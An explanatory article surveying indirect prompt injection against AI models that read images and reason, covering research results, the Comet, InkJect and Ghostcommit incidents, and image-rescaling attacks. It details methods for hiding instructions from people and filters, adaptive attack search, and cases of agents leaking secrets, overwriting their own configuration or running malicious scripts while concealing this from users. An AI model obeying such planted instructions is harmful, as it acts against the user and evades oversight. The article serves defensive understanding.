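# Indirect prompt injection in AI models that see and reason

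## What indirect prompt injection is, and what sight and reasoning add

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker plants an instruction in material that the model will read while it works for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file, and never interacts with the model directly. If the attack works, the model carries out this injected instruction instead of, or alongside, the user task, which is what its legitimate user asked for.

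*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) built such a CV for a supermarket cashier who wanted a data science job, and both models tested recommended the cashier.

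Models can now take in photographs, scanned documents and screenshots, so an injected instruction no longer has to be text that a filter can search. They can also reason in steps and operate other software, so an attacker can state a goal and leave the model to work out the actions.

### One sequence, with learned ranks

A language model repeatedly computes a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens so far. An application puts everything the model needs into that one sequence: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own earlier output, and whatever the software has fetched from outside. Images go into the same sequence in numerical form.

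Special tokens mark where each part of the input begins and what kind of part it is. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the system prompt should outrank the user, and the user should outrank search results and other outside content. Nothing in the model's architecture enforces this order, so developers train models to follow it. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues planted instructions in search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as it would have without them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also encourages models to follow this order, because the replies in it almost always follow the system prompt.

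Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which set in advance what is a command and what is data, so the database engine can never run the user's input. David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for data.

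In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the marks matter. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which marks surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical under every mark, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marks. Ye and colleagues then ran them over a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. With the correct marks, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all marks removed, and 85% with marks that labelled the whole conversation as user text. The marks made almost no difference because the classifiers' results depended on the style of the passages.

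In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the same measurement, from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where they measured the most.

This is slightly at odds with the results of Wallace and colleagues, whose training did make their model much harder to attack. Ye and colleagues explain the difference by saying that such training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, and does little to teach them to identify where text came from. If so, a model could score very well against known injections and still fail against a new one.

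### The 2023 account

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and most early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that text written by strangers could also steer an assistant that searches the web or opens email. The paper describes how an attacker can leave an instruction on a page for a search to find, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short injected instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

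They tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on mock applications they built with email, an address book and memory. In one test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. The chatbot asked its user, a researcher posing as a journalist, about work and pen names. Once it had the name, it offered a link with the name encoded in it. In a mock email program, the model read an incoming message and forwarded the injected instruction to people in the address book, much as a computer worm spreads.

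These were demonstrations, and Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates. They fed Bing Chat local files through a browser sidebar to avoid planting anything on the public web. Their results show that the attack was possible in 2023 but give little indication of how often it would have worked.

Their forecasts have held up well. They expected attackers to hide instructions in images, but had no access to the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. They had some success using a picture to change the behaviour of LLaVA, a smaller model that did accept images, and left it to others to make the method reliable and hard for people to notice. They had already seen that an attacker might only need to give an agent a goal. They also warned that systems that plan for themselves could pass injections to one another, or reinfect themselves by rereading their own plans.

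### Whose side the attacker is on

Jailbreaking is a different attack from indirect prompt injection, although the two often appear together. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as an attack in which the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In direct prompt injection the attacker is also the user, who overrides the developer's instructions, for instance to make a translation service do another job. In indirect prompt injection the user is the victim, and the model can leak private data, change files or move money without the user having asked for it.

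Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against jailbreaks, but it may not stop an injected instruction to pay a bill or forward an email, because these are ordinary requests that are wrong only when they come from the wrong source.

Usage varies. Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a system prompt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking."

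A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder extracts features from the image and passes them to the language model together with the text. Visual prompt injection is indirect prompt injection in which an image or screenshot contains the instruction.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. This text is added to the same sequence as everything else the model processes, and later output builds on it. A tool call is a structured output that makes other software do something, such as send an email or write a file.

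An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that "AI agent" has no settled definition, but its working description is close to this one. Every result an agent reads gives an attacker another place to inject instructions.

### What the attacker controls, and what counts as success

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls some piece of outside content, such as an image, a file, a page, or a single comment on a page. The attacker does not control the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or the tools, so an attacker who wants a payment made, for example, has to get the model to make it.

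Tests often give attackers more information than real attackers usually have. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each attacker could fill only one fixed slot in one outside source, but could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger.

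An attack succeeds when the attacker's goal is met, for example when the email has been sent. A model that only mentions the injected instruction has not been hijacked. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also required that the agent's final reply give the user no hint of the attack. They reasoned that users tend to read the reply and skip the long log of actions behind it.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. In the competition, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Counted by scenario, the rate was 100%, because at least one attack worked on at least one model in each of the 41 scenarios.

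Repetition has a similar effect. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. An attack that works 1% of the time then has a 22% chance of working at least once in 25 tries, and a 63% chance in 100. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (first published in January 2025), the average success rate of five kinds of attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, the formula would give almost 100% after 25 tries. The lower figure suggests that some of the attacks failed nearly every time.

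Success rates also depend on whether the attack was fixed or adaptive. Fixed attacks come from an existing collection, while attackers revise adaptive ones according to how the target model or its defence responds. A low success rate for fixed attacks may show only that the attacks were old. When CAISI tested that same model in a simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used while writing it.

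What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, sometimes with the model's probability scores attached. Attacks on commercial assistants are usually black-box, and the attacker may learn only whether the attack worked. Such an attacker can still build a white-box attack on a freely available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

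Many of the published numbers come from AgentDojo, a test bed that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing them within each environment gives 629 test cases. The injected instruction sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. A program then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for example by moving money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge as well. Researchers still use the test bed, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through it. But AgentDojo as published is text only, and its designers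 left agents that process images to future work.

### A supplier's invoice

Suppose a company's accounts office uses an assistant built on a vision-language model that reasons before it acts. The assistant has tools to read the inbox, look up purchase orders, send email and make payments. A supplier emails a scanned invoice, and the clerk asks the assistant to check it against the order and pay it. This scenario is plausible. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that extract data from invoices in PDF or image form, check them against purchase orders and make payments.

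The software can give the model the invoice as a picture or convert it to text first. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) compares the accuracy of these two methods. If the model gets the picture, an injected instruction could be in the small print, in type too pale for the clerk to notice, or in a computed pattern of pixels that contains no words. If the model gets extracted text, the instruction could be in a part of the file that the page never displays. An instruction could also be in the covering email, or on the supplier's website if the assistant checks something there.

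The possible harm depends on the assistant's tools. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows two terms from conventional security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the invoice is the source, and the tools are the potential sinks. If the assistant could only write summaries, the worst outcome would be a false summary. If it also had access to email or payments, it could send the company's past invoices to a stranger or transfer money. Because the assistant plans, the attacker might write only that the supplier's records need updating. The assistant could then find the open invoices, change the account details, pay them all and report to the clerk that everything matched.

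Attackers already target payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a live website containing instructions for coding agents to buy a bogus licence key with cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler tested its own agent on this site and a second fraudulent one, using 26 models in turn. Four made the fraudulent payment.

A dishonest invoice is an injection only when it gives the assistant a task that the clerk never set. If a fraudster prints the wrong account number in the usual box and the assistant pays that account, this isn't an injection, because the assistant has done the clerk's task with false data, as a human might.

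An honest invoice also contains instructions to pay a certain amount to a certain account by a certain date, and an assistant that ignored all of them would be useless. Wallace and colleagues want models to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the user's purpose and ignore the rest. A request to pay within 30 days fits the clerk's purpose, but a request to forward last year's invoices does not. A line saying that the supplier has changed banks may or may not fit it, and the assistant cannot tell from the page alone.

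## How words in a picture reach a model and are obeyed

When the accounts assistant gets the supplier's invoice as a picture, the model works from numbers computed from the pixels. Those numbers encode the invoice's wording, logo and layout, so no program has to turn the small print into text first.

### From pixels to tokens

*ResVision* (2026) describes how Qwen3.8, a vision-language model, processes an image. The model first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The lists then go through the vision encoder, a stack of layers that can combine information from different patches, such as a stroke in one patch and the strokes beside it. Finally, a small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token.

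Take an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It has 64 patches along each side, or 4,096 in total, and merging them two by two leaves 1,024 visual tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the same calculation as a formula for Qwen3-VL, an earlier model in the family. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide produces

$$\frac{H \times W}{16 \times 16 \times 4}$$

tokens. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is enough for about four letters of a line if the letters are eight pixels wide.

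A language model represents every typed token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers of a fixed length. The merging network turns the image into lists of the same length, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. The two kinds of token then form one sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image's lists go into the context like the embedding of any other token. When the model computes its next word, it can draw on the clerk's request and the invoice's small print through the same mechanism.

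Models differ in how much they compress an image. Gemma 3, one of the models in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), also starts with 4,096 patches but averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token represents 56 by 56 pixels. Other designs first cut a large image into tiles. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that the encoder processes each tile separately, so patches in different tiles cannot exchange information at that stage. Compression removes detail. *ResVision* reports that fine patterns inside a single token fade and that the borders between tokens can split a pattern. An attacker's lettering therefore has to be large and clear enough to stay legible after encoding.

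A filter that searches typed text, such as the body of an email, for suspicious phrases can't detect the same phrases in a picture. The picture contains no characters to search, and neither do the visual tokens made from it, which don't come from the model's fixed list of words and word pieces. A developer has to add a step that transcribes the image before the filter can search its wording.

### Reading and obeying

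Legible words in an image work as an attack only if the model can read them and then follows them as instructions. Some models can read the words but lack the ability to follow them.

Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*. The models they tested included GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test. They used 500 images, each with at least two tasks. The user typed one task, and a white strip above the image contained the other, with a line telling the model to drop its earlier instructions. An attack succeeded only if the model did the task in the strip correctly and did not do the user's. Attacks succeeded in 15.8% of cases on GPT-4V, 6.6% on Google's Gemini and less than 2% on each of three open models.

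Across the five models, attacks succeeded more often on those that scored higher on a separate test of reading text in images (correlation 0.861). Five models are very few for a correlation, and the two that read best were also better at following instructions in general. Reading ability cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4V read the strips accurately but switched tasks more often when it received the same words as typed text.

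Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested separately whether models could read an instruction in a picture and whether they would follow it. Zhu wrote a short instruction on a picture of a tiger and asked a range of models what the picture showed. Every model could report the wording when asked for it, but only the largest open model and the commercial models followed the instruction. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder one, to describe a different animal. The test used a single picture, so it illustrates the difference but does not reliably measure it.

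The main experiment used the open model that had followed the instruction, Llava-Next-72B, and 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The user asked for the breed and offered four options. Zhu wrote an instruction to give one of the wrong answers into the photograph in faint letters, changing no colour value by more than 32 levels out of 255. The model gave that wrong answer in up to 76.6% of cases, although it had been right 91.0% of the time without the attack. With a stricter limit of 8 levels, the best result was 37.6%. This was an easy test for the attack, because the instruction only had to change the answer to the user's question, and the wrong answer was already one of the options.

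Later work supports the link between larger models and being misled more often, with exceptions. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on text placed in everyday scenes, including more than 200 photographs of printed signs taken through smart glasses. The user asked ordinary questions, such as whether it was safe to walk ahead, and the attacker did not know their exact wording. A sign near a staircase that falsely described the way ahead as flat misled Qwen2.5-VL 19% of the time in the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and every time in the version with 72 billion.

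The Claude models were generally harder to mislead. A false sign about the exit misled GPT-4o mini but never the larger GPT-4o. How a developer trains a model may therefore matter as much as its size. Legibility also mattered, as the success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, fell from 67% at one metre from the sign to 29% at two and a half metres.

In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), most models answered less accurately when they received text as an image, and larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes such losses mainly to models writing out less step-by-step reasoning when the input is visual. It also finds much smaller losses, and sometimes none, on images of real documents. A model that can accurately read an invoice for a clerk can therefore also read instructions an attacker has written on it.

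### When the user has asked for something else

An injection's high success rate means less if the model had no other task. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo photographs with no accompanying typed text, and the injected instruction was to output a fixed phrase. The 12 wordings they tested had success rates between 73% and 100% when the lettering was bright purple.

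They then tried to make the lettering hard for people to notice. Blending each letter into the background pixel by pixel never got above 10%. Using a single colour close to the background's average reached 41%, and 64% when the instruction also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them. These results help show how faint the lettering can be before GPT-4 Turbo stops following it. But the tests included no user task to compete with the instruction, so the 64% gives little idea of how an assistant would behave when a clerk has asked it to do something.

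Doctors give a model a task when they use it, and Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) included one in their tests for *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They asked four models to describe medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, following a template. The injected instruction was to name the organ but call it healthy. Over 594 attacks, the share of cancers missed rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

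Those totals combine instructions typed into the prompt with instructions in the image, so they don't measure the visual attack alone. The injected instruction was also compatible with the user's request for a description, since a model that followed it still gave one, although a false one. Low contrast reduced the effect on the two Claude models but made little difference to GPT-4o or the fourth model, Reka Core.

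In a follow-up on surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested false text that contained no instruction. They asked models specific questions about 100 clips, such as whether there was bleeding, and overlaid a false status line, such as one saying that a detector had found no bleeding. When the line stayed up for the whole clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%.

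Zhang, Qadir and colleagues call this prompt injection, but it is false data by the test applied to the supplier's invoice, because the line gives the model no new task. These models still gave a lot of weight to a few words in the corner of a picture, even when visible bleeding contradicted them.

In none of these tests did the image have to make a model take a harmful action that the user had not requested.

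### Repeat-After-Me

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a realistic visual attack. The user must make a specific, legitimate request about the image, so that the attacker's instruction has to compete with it. The attacker may change only the image. The goal must be a concrete harmful act chosen by the attacker, not just a spoiled answer. Finally, the attack must work on leading commercial models with black-box access.

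They built 100 tasks from DocVQA, a collection of document images with questions about them, and gave the attacker two kinds of goal. In the first, the system prompt contained a fictional person's private details and an instruction not to reveal them, and the attacker tried to extract one particular detail. In the second, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker succeeded only if the model made a real tool call with exactly the right name and arguments, so a reply that only described the call was a failure.

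Existing methods did badly under these rules. Plain-language instructions written into the image triggered the tool in 18% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Opus 4.7, and they extracted no private data from any model. Chen and colleagues also computed optimised perturbations on other models, hoping they would transfer to these three, but their success rate was at most 10%.

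In the new method, the text in the image includes the output the attacker wants, or the beginning of it, and tells the model to produce that output. An ordinary injected instruction instead describes a task and is written to persuade the model to do it. With the new method, the model can comply without abandoning the user's task. A second language model revises the wording based on the target model's responses, trying 32 versions at a time for up to 50 rounds. It draws starting points from a library of wordings that worked before.

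With this method, tool calls succeeded in 47% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attempts to extract private data succeeded in 90% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the user's question about the document, then disclosed that a nursing licence had been suspended. Kimura and colleagues would have counted this as a failed attack because the model also did the user's task. Comparing their 15.8% with these newer figures therefore doesn't show how vulnerability has changed since 2024.

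Each percentage is the share of cases in which a search of up to 1,600 queries found a working image, not the chance that a single image works. Among successful searches for an image that triggers a tool call, the median was 17 rounds (over 500 queries) on Claude Opus 4.7 and one round on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Chen and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributed to the tool-call results:

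| Method | Average of all six models tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language instruction | 9% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Wanted output supplied | 32% | 32% | 6% | 4% |
| Library added | 51% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Adaptive search added | 77% | 85% | 47% | 47% |

On average, supplying the wanted output more than tripled the success rate before any search began. But on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, almost all of the gain came from the adaptive search. As in CAISI's tests, using only fixed wordings would have made both models look much safer than they were. Even the library figures overstate how well an attacker would do without adaptive search, because the library by then included wordings that adaptive searches had found.

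A real attacker may not know which model the victim uses or what the victim will ask. Images made for Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the tool in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Chen and colleagues kept the same model but moved the wording to a different document with a different question, the figures were 30% and 56%. Not knowing the model or the question cut success by a third to a little over half. The remaining risk is serious for anyone who processes many documents from strangers.

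The attack's weakness is that people can see it. The instruction was a clear line of text at the top of the page. Moving it to the centre reduced the success rate to 18% on Claude Opus 4.7 and to zero on GPT-5.5. Shrinking the letters to 8 pixels left success rates of 7% and 5%, and nearly matching the colours of the text and its background stopped the attack on both models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sensitive, and the attack still succeeded 77% of the time at the lowest contrast. A clerk who opened the invoice would probably notice the versions that worked best on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the assistant is meant to save the clerk from having to open it.

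Chen and colleagues put the image in the user's turn, as if the user had attached it. They did not test images returned by a tool call, where they expect the attack to be less effective because developers train models to give tool results less weight than the user's messages. If the accounts assistant uses a tool to fetch the invoice from the inbox, its risk may be lower than these figures suggest.

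### Adding an image to a message

The same paper tests an attack that combines text and an image. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to chat services such as Discord. Chen and colleagues simulated an agent of this kind in a Discord channel where the attacker was an untrusted member. The system prompt included a rule against following instructions in outside material, and additional warnings surrounded each untrusted message.

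The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite one of its configuration files with a sentence permitting something it would normally refuse. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt whenever it starts, so a successful attack would move the attacker's words from the least trusted part of the input to the most trusted. The agent also had to make the change without posting anything else that might alert the people in the channel.

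Text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after an adaptive search of 1,600 steps. When Chen and colleagues added an image optimised to work with a fixed text message, the success rate rose to 90% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The message was meant to make the model believe that what followed came from the agent's owner, and the image supplied the tool call. The result shows that an image can greatly strengthen a text attack, but Chen and colleagues give no figure for the image alone in this setting, so it is unclear how well the image would have worked without the text. A developer who tests an agent against malicious text and malicious images separately could miss an attack that needs both.

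Chen and colleagues then sent one of the images and one message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in an isolated container. The agent downloaded and ran a malicious script. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that the attack can work outside the simulation.

### Why typed text carries more weight

Plain instructions in an image work poorly even though the models can read them. Chen and colleagues offer some possible explanations, which they did not test. Models may get less training in following instructions from images than from text, and so treat words in a picture as part of the document. If so, for the attack to succeed, a model would have to read the words, recognise them as an instruction and then prefer them to the user's typed request. The attacker's goal also matters, because pushing an answer in a general direction is much easier than getting a tool call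 exactly right.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested the idea about training. They first wrote 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. Given only one instruction, six models followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or in an image. When one instruction was typed and the other was in an image, every model favoured the typed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Kimura and colleagues had seen the same preference in 2024 and suggested that models might read text in images poorly. Poor reading cannot explain the preference here, because the models followed instructions in the same kind of image when there was no conflicting typed instruction.

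Zhang, Baroian and colleagues then compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what people ask. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate from 2% to 69% for typed injections, but only from 0% to 5% for injections in images. The pattern was weaker in the largest model, InternVL3.5-38B, which followed half of the typed injections even before tuning.

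In their last and most direct experiment, they trained three models on harmless instructions shown as images, with no attacks in the training data, and the success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The models had learned to act on instructions in pictures, including an attacker's. Two models that accept audio also followed injected instructions less often when the instructions were spoken than when they were written, which suggests that the cause is not specific to vision.

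The preference for typed text protects some models much more than others. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose using this preference as a defence by turning all outside text into images before the model reads it. In their tests on AgentDojo with a fixed set of attacks, the defence cut the attacks' success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83% to 42%. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was at or near zero with or without the defence.

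They also collected attacks from human experts and automated searches, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked. Attackers succeeded in 19% of cases with text and 17% with images on GPT-5.5, and in 14% and 12% on Claude Opus 4.7. Switching from text to images therefore gave these two models almost no extra protection against persistent attackers.

The rates for images are well below the 47% that Chen and colleagues found for tool calls on the same two models. The tasks and attacks differed, so no single cause explains the gap. But on AgentDojo the images arrived as tool results, and Chen and colleagues expected their own attack to be weaker when delivered that way.

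Since the preference for typed text comes from training, different training could remove it. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues expect the gap to be much smaller in models that learn to take instructions from images, either through deliberate training or as a side effect of learning to operate software from what is on the screen.

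## Images that hide their instructions from people

The images that worked best on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in *Repeat-After-Me* were easy for a person to spot. To hide an instruction, an attacker needs a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives. Lettering can be too faint or small for a person to read. Software that shrinks an image before the model receives it can turn it into a different picture. An attacker can also compute a pattern of pixel changes that contains no words.

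An attacker needs to know almost nothing about the target to hide instructions in faint lettering. An attack that uses rescaling depends on the program that shrinks the image, and one that uses a computed pattern usually depends on the model's weights.

### Faint and tiny text

People notice lettering only if it contrasts enough with its background, whereas a model receives the colours as numbers. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, letters with a value of 250 on a white background of 255 are nearly invisible on a screen, but a vision encoder can sometimes recover their shapes from the difference in values. If the letters had the same value as the background, the pixels would contain no trace of them.

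Tiny text can go unnoticed because people often view large images shrunk to fit their screens. Letters 24 pixels high on a scan 4,000 pixels wide shrink to 6 pixels when a clerk views the whole page in a window 1,000 pixels wide. A model that receives the scan at full size gets the letters at 24 pixels.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Chaikin and Sahib work at Brave, which makes a rival browser. Comet let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. The attacker's page contained an image with pale blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant followed the instructions in the text and used its browser tools for the attacker. Such text is hard for people to see because blue light contributes only about 7% of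 a colour's brightness in the standard formula for computer screens, so two colours can differ a lot in blue and still look almost equally bright.

Comet's code is not public, so Chaikin and Sahib could not tell how it read the text. They suspected optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters, and they concluded that the extracted text reached the model with nothing to separate it from the user's question. If they were right, the model would have received the injected instruction as ordinary text, without the disadvantage that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues measured for instructions in pictures.

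Brave demonstrated this attack on one product and did not report a success rate. The possible harm was serious because the assistant acts through the user's logged-in accounts, so an instruction on one website could lead it to act in the user's bank or email account. Brave told Perplexity about the problem on October 1 and published the details on October 21.

DeepKeep, an AI security company, announced a similar attack called InkJect in 2026. The attacker puts an image in a public repository (a shared collection of a project's files) and waits for someone's coding assistant to fetch it. IT-Online describes a test in which a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. Without telling the developer, the assistant also added a login system for members, with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access.

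DeepKeep hid the text in two ways. It used white or almost white lettering on a white background, and it skewed or distorted lettering so that OCR software returned nonsense or nothing while the model could still read it. The second method matters to developers who transcribe images to search them for suspicious phrases, because the transcript may differ from what the model reads. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all followed instructions hidden by either method.

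IT-Online reports that success rates varied between the models but gives no figures, so "obeyed" could mean anything from once to every time. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Chen and colleagues, whose attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed when the text was nearly the same colour as its background. Those models are newer, and the attack on them needed an exact tool call unrelated to the user's question, whereas adding a login system is much closer to what a developer building a website might want.

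DeepKeep also says that the models would have refused the same commands as typed text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Both could be true if the typed commands resembled attacks that the models had learned to recognise, but this can't be checked without success rates for both forms.

### Images that nobody opens

An attacker doesn't need faint lettering if no person will look at the image. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack it called Ghostcommit. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the attacker proposes a change to a software project that includes a PNG image and a text file of the kind that coding agents read for a project's rules. The text file refers the agent to the image.

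Nothing happens until a developer asks the agent for some ordinary piece of work. The agent then reads the rules, opens the image and follows its instructions, copying the project's passwords and access keys into the source code in disguised form. In one run with the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Sonnet, according to Hyrax (2026), the agent wrote the whole file of secrets as 311 numbers on its first try. Standard scanners did not flag the numbers because they look for secrets as text and do not convert such numbers back into characters. Anyone who could see the published code could decode the secrets.

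The researchers also tested automated reviewers on the image. CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews proposed changes, skips PNG files by default. Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, found nothing wrong. They then made an image containing the words "malicious prompt injection" and an undisguised instruction to read the secrets, and both tools still passed it. The text was clearly legible, so better detection of faint text would not have helped.

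Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it read the same rules but refused, saying that sending secrets out would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* likewise concludes that the attack's success depended almost entirely on the tool. A coding tool controls which files the model reads, what standing instructions accompany them and which actions need approval, so testing the model alone would have missed these differences.

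Like the Discord attack in *Repeat-After-Me*, Ghostcommit combined text with an image. The typed rules told the agent to trust the picture, and the researchers added a fake incident report and a 50-line program to make those rules look genuine. The attack therefore doesn't show how effective the image would have been alone.

### Images that change when software shrinks them

Many systems shrink large images before a model processes them, to save computation or to fit a size limit. The simplest method is nearest-neighbour reduction, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Suppose the accounts assistant's software shrinks a scan from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. The software keeps one pixel from each block of 4 by 4, and the other 15 have no effect on the result.

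An attacker who knows which pixels survive can control the entire shrunken image by changing only those pixels. Where the hidden letters should appear, the attacker blackens the one pixel in 16 that survives and leaves the rest white. At full size, that area gives off about 6% less light than the white around it and looks pale grey, but in the shrunken image the letters are solid black.

Other methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted sum of several old ones:

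$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the old pixel values, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ add up to 1. Bicubic reduction, a common choice, uses the 16 nearest pixels. In a fourfold reduction without extra smoothing, each of the four central pixels has a weight of about a third, and the other 12 have small weights, some of them negative. The attacker can therefore concentrate the changes on four pixels in each block of 16. If all 16 had the same weight, the average of the block would have to change as much as the new pixel does, and a person would see the lettering at full size too.

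Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* traces the idea to 2020 work from TU Braunschweig, which targeted older image-recognition systems. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, applied it to assistants. The researchers first sent each product test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Distortions in the results revealed which shrinking method the product used and which software library, since libraries implement the same method differently. The researchers then calculated changes to a picture with large dark areas so that shrinking it would turn the background red and leave the lettering black and readable.

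The attack worked on these products:

- Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant
- Gemini's web interface, and its programming interface through a separate command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

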